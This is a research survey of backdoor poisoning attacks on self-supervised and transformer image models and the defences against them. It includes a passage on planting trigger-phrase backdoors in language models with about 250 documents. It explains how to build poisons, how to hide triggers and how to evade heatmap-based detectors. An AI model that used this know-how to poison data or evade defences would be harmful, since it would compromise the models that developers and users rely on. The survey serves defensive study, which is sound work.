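On the full ImageNet, the researchers poisoned every Rottweiler image, 0.1% of the training set. The trigger produced 1,013 false positives with MoCo v2, compared with 52 for a clean model. That is only about 2% of the 49,950 test images from other categories, but the model also put many images with the trigger into related categories, and the five categories that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds. In another test, they spread the same number of poisons over ten kinds of cat, and five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats. An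 attacker could therefore target a broad group such as "cat" instead of a single category.

Putting the trigger on random images had much less effect. When 5% of ImageNet-100 (about 6,500 images) was poisoned this way, accuracy on patched images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean model. Saha and colleagues think the network did not form a strong association because the trigger appeared with every category.

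### Why the trigger becomes a sign of the category

Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the trigger looks nearly the same in every view, whereas a dog's appearance changes with the crop. Detecting the trigger is therefore an easy way for the network to match two views of a poisoned image. In the training data the trigger appears only with Rottweilers, so the network learns to associate it with them. At test time, adding the trigger to a photograph of something else can cause it to be classified as a Rottweiler.

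Another possible explanation is that random cropping sometimes leaves the trigger in one view and removes it from the other. Training would then match a view of the trigger with a view of the dog, linking the two directly. To test this, the researchers changed MoCo v2's training so that one view of each poison always came from the patched image and the other from its clean original. Average false positives dropped from 461 to 52. They then added poisons from random categories with the trigger in both views, so that the network could learn what the trigger looked like. The average was 47. The attack therefore seems to need the trigger in both views of the target category.

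The low false positive counts for Jigsaw and RotNet also fit the explanation, because these methods do not match views. However, their classifiers were only about 20% accurate, so their features may have been too poor for the attack to exploit. The tests with 10% of the labels make this less likely, because accuracy on clean images rose to 35% for Jigsaw and 41% for RotNet while false positives stayed below 50. The poisons still reduced RotNet's accuracy on patched images to 26.6%, compared with 34.6% for a clean model, but the errors did not go to the target category.

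The masked autoencoder (MAE) result is harder to interpret because the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead of fitting a linear classifier, and this alone could have weakened the backdoor. Pirsiavash's group later re-examined MAE.

### Removing the backdoor by distillation

As a defence, Saha and colleagues used knowledge distillation, training a new "student" network to imitate the backdoored "teacher" using only clean unlabelled images. Because the trigger does not appear in these images, the student should not learn the teacher's response to it.

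Distillation usually compares the category probabilities of the two networks, but a self-supervised network has no categories. The researchers therefore used CompRess, an earlier method from Pirsiavash's group. CompRess measures how similar each image is to a random set of other images, called anchors, and turns the similarities into a probability distribution. Training minimises the difference between the teacher's distribution $p_T$ and the student's distribution $p_S$:

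$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The student learns which images the teacher considers similar, without having to copy its features number by number.

The researchers tested the defence on MoCo v2 models with a poison rate of 1%:

| Clean data used for distillation | Accuracy on clean images | False positives on patched images |
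|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| 25% of ImageNet-100 | 44.6% | 38 |
| 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

Even the smallest clean set removed nearly all the false positives, and the defender didn't need to know the trigger or the target. But accuracy fell by 5.5 points when the clean set was 25% of the data, and by 18 points when it was 5%. The defender also needs images known to be clean, about 32,000 of them for 25% of ImageNet-100, which is a lot for someone who scraped the data because checking it was too expensive. The group's next defence, PatchSearch, instead searches the training set for the poisoned images.

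### Two other attacks from 2021

Saha and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to study backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning. They posted the paper in May 2021, and two related papers followed within three months.

In June 2021, Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* described an attack on models like CLIP, which learn by matching images with their captions. They added a small patch to random images and paired them with captions about the target category. With 300 poisoned examples among three million (0.01%), the attack succeeded 50% of the time when the model classified images by comparing them with text descriptions. It sometimes had no effect on a linear classifier that used the same model's features. The captions serve much like labels, because the attacker can use them to link the patch to any category. Carlini and Terzis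 cite Saha and colleagues' paper and claim to be first only for models that combine images and text.

In August, *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) also claimed to be the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. The attacker alters the weights of a finished network and passes it on, without poisoning any training data. The altered network gives any image with the trigger nearly the same features as a few reference images of the target category, while the features of clean images barely change. In one test, a traffic-sign classifier built on an altered network that had been pre-trained on CIFAR-10 misread 99% of images with the trigger as the target category. Jia, Liu and Gong also attacked networks released by Google and OpenAI.

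The dates support Saha and colleagues' claim, at least for poisoning unlabelled images. The two attacks' success rates are not comparable, because an attacker who can set the weights directly has far more power than one who can only post photographs.

### Less visible triggers and another account of the cause

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (ICCV 2023), Li, Pang and colleagues kept the poisoning scenario but replaced the patch. Their attack, CTRL, separates an image's colour from its brightness and strengthens selected frequencies in the colour channels. The pattern is hard to see, and it survives cropping because it covers the whole image. The attacker can use a weak pattern in the poisoned images to avoid notice and a stronger one at test time.

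They compared CTRL with a randomly placed patch at a poison rate of 1%. The table gives the range of attack success rates across SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, another method that matches views:

| Dataset | Patch | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 33.2–53.1% | 61.9–85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 4.2–6.3% | 42.3–83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5–10.2% | 20.4–39.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 99% is for CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, using a pattern five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. CTRL's lead on ImageNet-100 may also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues measured 7.6% for the patch with BYOL, whereas Saha and colleagues had reported 29% at half the poison rate. Li and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which could explain some of the difference. CTRL's 37.9% with BYOL is a modest improvement on the original 29%.

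Li and colleagues also explain the cause differently. Suppose the features of a poison are a mixture of the features of the clean image $x$ and those of the trigger $r$, with weight $\alpha$ on the trigger. If $x^+$ and $r^+$ are the image and trigger as they appear in the other view, the similarity that training increases is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+)+f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

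The part in square brackets measures how similar the trigger's features are to those of the target category. Training the model to match the two views therefore makes these features more similar, an effect that Li and colleagues call entanglement.

If this is right, a trigger can be too strong, because a trigger that dominates the features leaves little of the target category to be pulled towards. Li and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the trigger, the attack's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero, whereas in ordinary supervised training it stayed near 100%. This is difficult to explain if the network only needs an easily detected trigger. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) likewise concludes that the network must learn both the trigger and the object from the poisoned images. Saha and colleagues' account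 fits these findings if it adds the condition that the object remains recognisable.

Later work also complicates the experiment with the trigger in one view. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue that a pasted patch often fails because the rest of the test image still dominates the features, so a panda with a trigger is still represented mostly as a panda. They made poisoned images by placing a photograph of the target category next to an unrelated photograph with the trigger, arranged so that one random crop would often show the trigger on the unrelated image and the other would show the target. Success rates on ImageNet-100 were 1.2% to 45.9% higher than with earlier poisoning attacks.

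In this design the trigger works from one view, probably because the unrelated photograph in Chen and colleagues' poisons keeps changing, which leaves the trigger as the only reliable clue that the two views belong together. In Saha and colleagues' test, both views showed the same dog, so the network could match them and ignore the trigger. The rival explanation therefore fails for triggers pasted on the target object, but an attacker can build poisons for which it holds.

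Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the trigger imperceptible in a different way in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025). They found that invisible triggers designed for supervised learning work poorly against self-supervised learning because they resemble the random colour changes that training teaches the network to ignore. Their method optimises a trigger to differ from those changes while keeping the image close to the original. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on average. Beatrix, a detector that correctly sorted 97.5% of clean and patched images for a BadEncoder model, did no better than chance against it. As in BadEncoder, the attacker controls the network's training, so the 99% is not evidence that someone who can only post images online could do as well.

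### Whether a few hundred poisons are enough

Saha and colleagues suggested that an attacker might need only a few hundred poisoned images even in a much larger dataset. This would be true if success depended on the number of poisoned images and not on their share of the dataset. Their main experiments can't separate the two, because the size of ImageNet-100 was fixed and adding poisoned images also raised their share.

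Their ImageNet-1k test allows a rough comparison with ImageNet-100. Poisoning a whole category meant about 1,300 poisoned images in both datasets, but the success rate was 34% on ImageNet-100 and 2% on ImageNet-1k, where the poison rate was ten times lower. This counts only weakly against the suggestion, because the larger test used a single target and some images that might otherwise have been classified as Rottweilers were classified as one of its many other dog breeds.

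Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects a backdoor attack on models trained on captioned images. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and measured how similar the features of patched images became. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well on datasets of 50,000 and three million examples. With 75, it worked on up to one million examples but weakened at two and three million. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, provided there were enough of them. Larger models were also easier to backdoor.

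The strongest evidence comes from a different kind of model, language models, which learn to predict text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards.

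The rule applies to backdoors, but not to every effect of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of a language model's training text without planting a trigger, and the model's general quality fell further as the poison rate rose.

The language-model result may not apply to unlabelled images, for two reasons. The poisoned documents show the model exactly what to do after the trigger, whereas an image model has to learn the link between trigger and category indirectly. The share of poisons within the target category may also matter. Saha and colleagues' 650 poisons were half of all the images in that category, and the attack almost failed when the share was reduced to 5%. In a billion scraped photographs, 650 poisoned images of dogs would be a far smaller share of the dog images. Repeating the ImageNet comparison with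 many targets and several dataset sizes would give a firmer answer for image-only training.

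## Defences, newer architectures and later attacks (2022 to 2026)

Distillation removed backdoors from self-supervised models, but it reduced accuracy and required many images known to be clean. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (CVPR 2023), Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, a team from UC Davis and Meta AI that included Pirsiavash, proposed PatchSearch, a defence that doesn't require any images known to be clean. It finds poisoned images in the training set so that the developer can delete them. The developer doesn't need labels or knowledge of the trigger or target category.

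### How PatchSearch works

The developer first trains a self-supervised model on all the data, including the poisoned images. This model has a backdoor, but its features help to expose the poisoned images. The developer sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each image to the cluster whose average features are closest to its own. Poisoned images tend to land in the same clusters because images with the trigger have similar features.

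The next step is to find the part of an image that put it in its cluster. Grad-CAM normally makes a heatmap from a category score, which a self-supervised model doesn't have, so Tejankar and colleagues use the similarity between the image's features and the centre of its cluster. They then cut out the 60-by-60-pixel window where the heatmap is strongest as the candidate trigger.

To test a candidate, they paste it on 1,000 other images and count how many move to the cluster it came from. For a candidate $t_i$ cut from image $x_i$ in cluster $y_i$, the poison score is

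$$\text{score}(x_i)=\#\{x\in X_f:\ c(x)\neq y_i\ \text{ and }\ c(x\oplus t_i)=y_i\}$$

where $X_f$ is the set of test images, $c(x)$ is the cluster of image $x$, and $\oplus$ means pasting. A dog's ear should move few images, while a trigger should move many. The test images lie close to the centres of their own clusters, which makes them hard to move.

Only about 650 of the 127,000 images are poisons, so scoring every image would waste time. The search instead scores two random images from each cluster and gives the cluster the higher of the two scores. It then drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters and repeats until none are left. In total it scores only about 8,000 images, mostly from suspicious clusters.

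The search finds only some of the poisoned images, so Tejankar and colleagues train a small classifier to find the rest. They paste the 20 highest-scoring patches on training images at random sizes and positions, and train the classifier to tell these images from ones they haven't altered. Some of the images they haven't altered are already poisoned, so the researchers leave out the most suspicious tenth of the dataset and average the predictions of five classifiers. The developer then deletes every flagged image and trains a new model on the remaining data.

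In one test the search took an hour and a half, compared with about 16 hours to train a model. Most of the time therefore goes to training twice, although Tejankar and colleagues suggest in the paper's supplement that the first model doesn't have to be fully trained.

### How well it works

The researchers repeated Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100 with the same ten targets and triggers. They used ResNet-18 and the larger ViT-B, which they trained with MoCo v3.

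| Model used for the search | Poison rate | Share of poisons found | Images removed | Share of removed images that were poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 1,115 | 58.8% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1.0% | 99.0% | 2,368 | 59.5% |

About half of the deleted images were clean, but a few hundred clean images are a small loss in a set this large. ViT-B's accuracy on clean images was 70.6% before the defence and 70.2% after it.

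Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, an existing training method that pastes a crop of one training image onto another and trains the network to match both, in proportion to their areas. The table shows false positives on patched images, out of a possible 4,950:

| Model and poison rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Model trained without poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
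| MoCo v3, ViT-B, 0.5% | 1,709 | 232 | 40 | 19 | 27 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B, 1.0% | 2,536 | 434 | 76 | 41 | 27 |
| BYOL, ResNet-18, 0.5% | 2,080 | 365 | 33 | 23 | 25 |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18, 0.5% | 703 | 124 | 37 | 29 | 35 |

(The 232 is the average of the per-category results in the supplement. The main paper prints 242.)

i-CutMix helps even though it doesn't look for poisons, and it raised ViT-B's accuracy on clean images by five points. The researchers think it forces the network to use the whole image instead of one small region. In a test with Rottweiler as the target, pasting black boxes or random noise did almost nothing, so covering part of the image is not enough. Pasting crops without the proportional matching left only 104 false positives, compared with 268 for full i-CutMix, but gave up most of the gain in accuracy.

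PatchSearch also worked against stronger versions of the attack. When the attacker pasted five triggers on each poisoned image instead of one, PatchSearch reduced false positives from 1,997 to 42. With a trigger of 100 by 100 pixels, they fell from 2,482 to 35. The defender doesn't know the trigger's size, so the researchers suggest trying several window sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average. On a clean dataset, PatchSearch deleted about 5% of the images and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

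The original attack had always targeted a category from the pre-training data. Tejankar and colleagues tested a category from outside it by adding 700 poisoned photographs of a dish, such as steak, to ImageNet-100 and then using the trained model to classify food. The trigger produced 3,127 false positives on average, which shows that an attacker can target a category that matters only in the victim's later application. PatchSearch reduced that average to 32.

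### Distillation, fine-tuning and masked autoencoders

On MoCo v2 models with a poison rate of 1%, PatchSearch left 50 false positives and an accuracy of 49.4% on clean images. Distillation with a clean quarter of the data left slightly fewer false positives, but its accuracy was almost five points lower. PatchSearch is the better choice for a developer with scraped data and no clean set.

Fine-tuning the whole network on clean labelled images, instead of fitting only a linear classifier, reduced ViT-B's false positives from 1,709 to 686. This is a weak defence by itself, but it requires no extra work if the developer already planned to fine-tune.

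The experiments also help explain why masked autoencoders had seemed resistant in Saha and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, a backdoored masked autoencoder had 98 false positives, compared with 17 for a MoCo v3 model defended with PatchSearch and i-CutMix. The defended model was also more accurate (78.2% against 65.7%), although the gap nearly closed with 10% of the labels. Tejankar and colleagues use this to argue for defending MoCo v3 rather than switching methods. However, an undefended MoCo v3 model had 686 false positives after the same kind of fine-tuning. It used ViT-B, as the autoencoder did, so neither fine-tuning nor the type of network fully explains the autoencoder's resistance. The comparison is rough because the autoencoder figure covers four targets and the undefended MoCo v3 figure covers ten.

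### Stronger attacks and invisible triggers

PatchSearch can find a trigger only if the model has learned to react to it. When the researchers searched with MoCo v2 and ResNet-18, only about half of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. They had to filter the data with ViT-B, which is easier to backdoor, and then train the MoCo v2 model on what was left. The weak backdoor in the original MoCo v2 model still succeeded 14% of the time, enough to do harm, and a developer may not know which model would expose it best.

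PatchSearch can also fail against a strong backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested it against their poisons made of two photographs side by side. With MoCo v2, PatchSearch deleted 38,710 images, about 30% of the dataset, but found only 46% of the poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 61%. With SimSiam, it found 49% of the poisons and the success rate fell from 97% to 77%. The trigger was an ordinary visible patch, the kind PatchSearch is meant to catch. PatchSearch may have missed poisons because its heatmap highlighted the target photograph instead of the trigger, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy.

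In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced PoisonCAM, which reverses PatchSearch's test. It covers parts of an image and checks whether the image's cluster changes, assuming that hiding the trigger will change it. They report 96% accuracy in detecting triggers on ImageNet-100, compared with 3% for the previous best method, which was probably PatchSearch. The 3% is hard to reconcile with the 98% of poisons that Tejankar and colleagues reported finding, so the two figures may measure different things.

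Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that PatchSearch works only against patch triggers that are smaller than the objects in the images. Many later attacks, including CTRL and the invisible trigger of Zhang and colleagues, don't use a patch. *DSBA* (2026) proposes another hidden trigger for self-supervised models, and *FIDA* (2026) attacks models that learn from unlabelled faces.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security 2024) explains why defences borrowed from supervised learning don't fill this gap. Many rely on the model learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, or on poisoned images forming a group apart from the rest of their category. In self-supervised training, the trigger and target category become entangled, which weakens both signs. When isolating 1% of the data, a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning found 92.8% of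 the poisoned images with a supervised model and 2.4% with a SimCLR model.

The researchers had more success removing the densest clusters in feature space, where images with the trigger lay much closer together than clean images did. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, this removed 96.6% of CTRL's poisons and 10.2% of the clean images, and retraining cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 13.3%. With a stricter setting, the method missed about 100 of the 500 poisons, and the attack success rate was 43.8%. The method doesn't need a visible patch, but the result depends heavily on settings that a defender would have to choose without knowing the attack.

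Other defences check each image when the model is in use, without changing the training data. *DeDe* (2024) uses a decoder, a network that turns features back into images. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 for DeDe against Saha and colleagues' attack and 0.87 against their own. On ImageNet-100 the scores were 0.52 and 0.58, close to guessing. *DEFUSE* (2026) also rebuilds images from features, using public image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and compares the meaning of the rebuilt image with that of the original. If a panda with a trigger has the features of a dog, the rebuilt image should look like a dog. The defender doesn't need the training data, so the method suits someone who has downloaded a finished model. Researchers still refer to PatchSearch, a defence for people who control the training data, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation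 Models Robustness* (2026) describes it among the existing defences.

### Backdoors in vision transformers

ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In the self-attention layers, the network updates each token with information from all the others and computes from the image how much each one counts.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (WACV 2024), Subramanya, Koohpayegani, Pirsiavash and colleagues studied how this design affects backdoors. In an earlier version, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), they wrote that to their knowledge they were the first to show that transformers are vulnerable. The final version cites a 2021 attack on transformers and doesn't repeat the claim.

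They compared seven networks on the full ImageNet under three attacks. Two were BadNets and the group's own hidden-trigger attack. The third, WaNet, warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch. For each of ten random pairs of categories, they added 600 poisons (0.05% of the training set) and retrained only the last layer. The table shows how often images from the source category ended up in the target category:

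| Network | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base (attention) | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT (attention) | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| PatchConv (convolution, then attention) | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
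| ResMLP (no attention) | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust network in their abstract, but CaiT has a slightly worse average because it did so badly against the hidden trigger. ResMLP has the best average by a wide margin. It mixes information between squares using the same weights for every image, and they think this makes it harder for the few tokens containing the trigger to dominate.

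To test the role of attention more directly, they replaced the attention layers in a smaller transformer, ViT-Small, with ResMLP's mixing layers. Attack success fell for all three attacks, from an average of 50.9% to 37.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 5.5 points. This is better evidence than the comparison between whole networks, which differ in many ways, but the loss of accuracy means the altered network may resist backdoors partly because it has learned weaker features. PatchConv counts against that explanation, because it was among the most accurate networks and no easier to attack than the convolutional ones. It also shows that a network can use some attention without being as vulnerable as ViT.

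ResMLP's advantage shrinks when the victim trains the whole network on poisoned data, so choosing a different type of network then offers little protection. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* reports that BadNets succeeded 98.4% of the time on ViT-Small and 89.2% on ResMLP in this setting.

### Blocking the trigger

Transformers were easier to attack, but they also made the trigger easier to find. On transformers, Subramanya and colleagues used a heatmap method that combines the attention weights from all layers with gradients. When they attacked ViT-Base with a hidden trigger, the heatmap highlighted the trigger, although it never appeared in the training images. Grad-CAM on a ResNet50 usually highlighted something else. Two other heatmap methods did no better on ResNet18.

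This suggested a simple defence. The defender classifies the image, finds the 30-by-30-pixel window that most influenced the prediction, blacks it out and classifies the image again.

| Network | Attack success, before and after blocking | Accuracy on clean images, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.0% → 76.9% |
| CaiT | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.7% → 74.2% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.3% → 76.0% |
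| VGG16 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.6% → 59.0% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.9% → 63.5% |

The hidden-trigger attack succeeded less often on ViT-Base with blocking (16.4%) than on ResMLP without blocking (23.2%). Blocking also raised ViT-Base's accuracy on attacked images from 21.4% to 66.0%.

Also removing the most influential tokens during training made the network less dependent on any one region. Attack success was then 42.0% without blocking and 8.0% with it. The defence doubles classification time. It works best when the blocked window matches the trigger's size, though every size from 10 to 70 pixels helped. It did little against triggers that cover the whole image, lowering WaNet's success only from 41.8% to 36.0%, compared with 39.6% when a random region was blocked.

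Grad-CAM's failure on convolutional networks seems to conflict with PatchSearch, which used it successfully on ResNet-18. The results probably differ because PatchSearch looks for triggers that appeared many times in the data used to train the whole network. In the hidden-trigger attack, the trigger never appears in the training data, and only the network's last layer changes.

### Attackers who know the defence

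PatchSearch and blocking both rely on a heatmap to find the trigger, but the group showed in 2018 that an attacker can optimise a patch so that a heatmap doesn't highlight it. Neither paper tests this kind of attack, though researchers have tested it against older defences that use Grad-CAM.

*SentiNet* (2018) describes a defence that cuts out the region of an incoming image that is hottest on a heatmap and pastes it on clean images, much as PatchSearch does with training images. The paper reports that the heatmap can be manipulated precisely, but that reducing the heat on a patch also makes the patch less effective. It concludes that an attacker can't have both low heat and an effective patch. Experiments with hidden patches by Pirsiavash's group suggest that this is too optimistic, since those patches still reached their target most of the time.

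An attacker who controls the training can do better. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), the attacker adds a penalty to the training loss so that images with the trigger produce heatmaps like those of normal images. The backdoored model evaded SentiNet and lost only 0.3% of its accuracy. *Februus* (2019) reports better results for its own defence, which removes the hottest region and fills in the gap. Weak penalties had almost no effect on this defence, while strong ones made the network less confident, which a defender could notice.

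Blocking is probably vulnerable to this kind of attack, because Subramanya and colleagues include victims who pay an outsider to train the model, and that outsider could add a similar penalty for the transformer's heatmap. A simpler attack would put two copies of the trigger on the test image, since the defence covers only one window. Both ideas are untested inferences.

In *Megatron*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing the blocking defence directly. They designed a trigger for transformers by optimising how the attention layers respond to it, and kept the correct labels on the poisoned images. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and evaded several defences better than earlier attacks did. One of those defences, "BaVT", is probably the blocking defence. This is only moderate evidence against blocking, because an attack can evade a defence better than earlier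 attacks did without defeating it.

PatchSearch should be harder to mislead, because the attacker can only post images and can't control the loss. The final classifier also doesn't use heatmaps. If the search finds 20 good examples of the trigger, the classifier can recognise it in poisons whose heatmaps missed it. An attacker would therefore have to hide the trigger in nearly all the poisons the search examines. Using many different triggers, or one made of separate pieces that don't fit in a single window, might work better. The five-trigger test doesn't rule this out, because each of the five copies was a complete trigger. Chen and colleagues' results show that changing the layout of the poisons can be enough, even without deliberately trying to fool the heatmap.

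### BrainWash, SlowFormer and recent work

Two further attacks from 2024 have goals other than making a model predict a wrong label chosen by the attacker. *BrainWash: A Poisoning Attack to Forget in Continual Learning* (CVPR 2024) targets models that learn one task after another. These models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem that much continual learning research tries to prevent. BrainWash uses poisoned data to make the model forget earlier tasks, which a developer who tested only the newest task could miss.

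*SlowFormer* (CVPR 2024) returns to adversarial patches, but uses them to attack a model's efficiency. Some vision transformers save computation by doing less work on easy images. Pirsiavash and colleagues published one such design, Adaptive Token Sampling, in 2022. SlowFormer's single patch, meant to work on any image, makes these transformers use more computation and energy. This could matter for a device that runs on a battery or has to respond quickly, even if every prediction stays correct.

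PatchSearch received part of its funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the standards agency NIST, and the companies Shell and Oracle. The bibliography *Hamed Pirsiavash* lists three papers from 2025, on separating the objects in an image, generating difficult training images and compressing neural networks. None of their titles mentions attacks or security.
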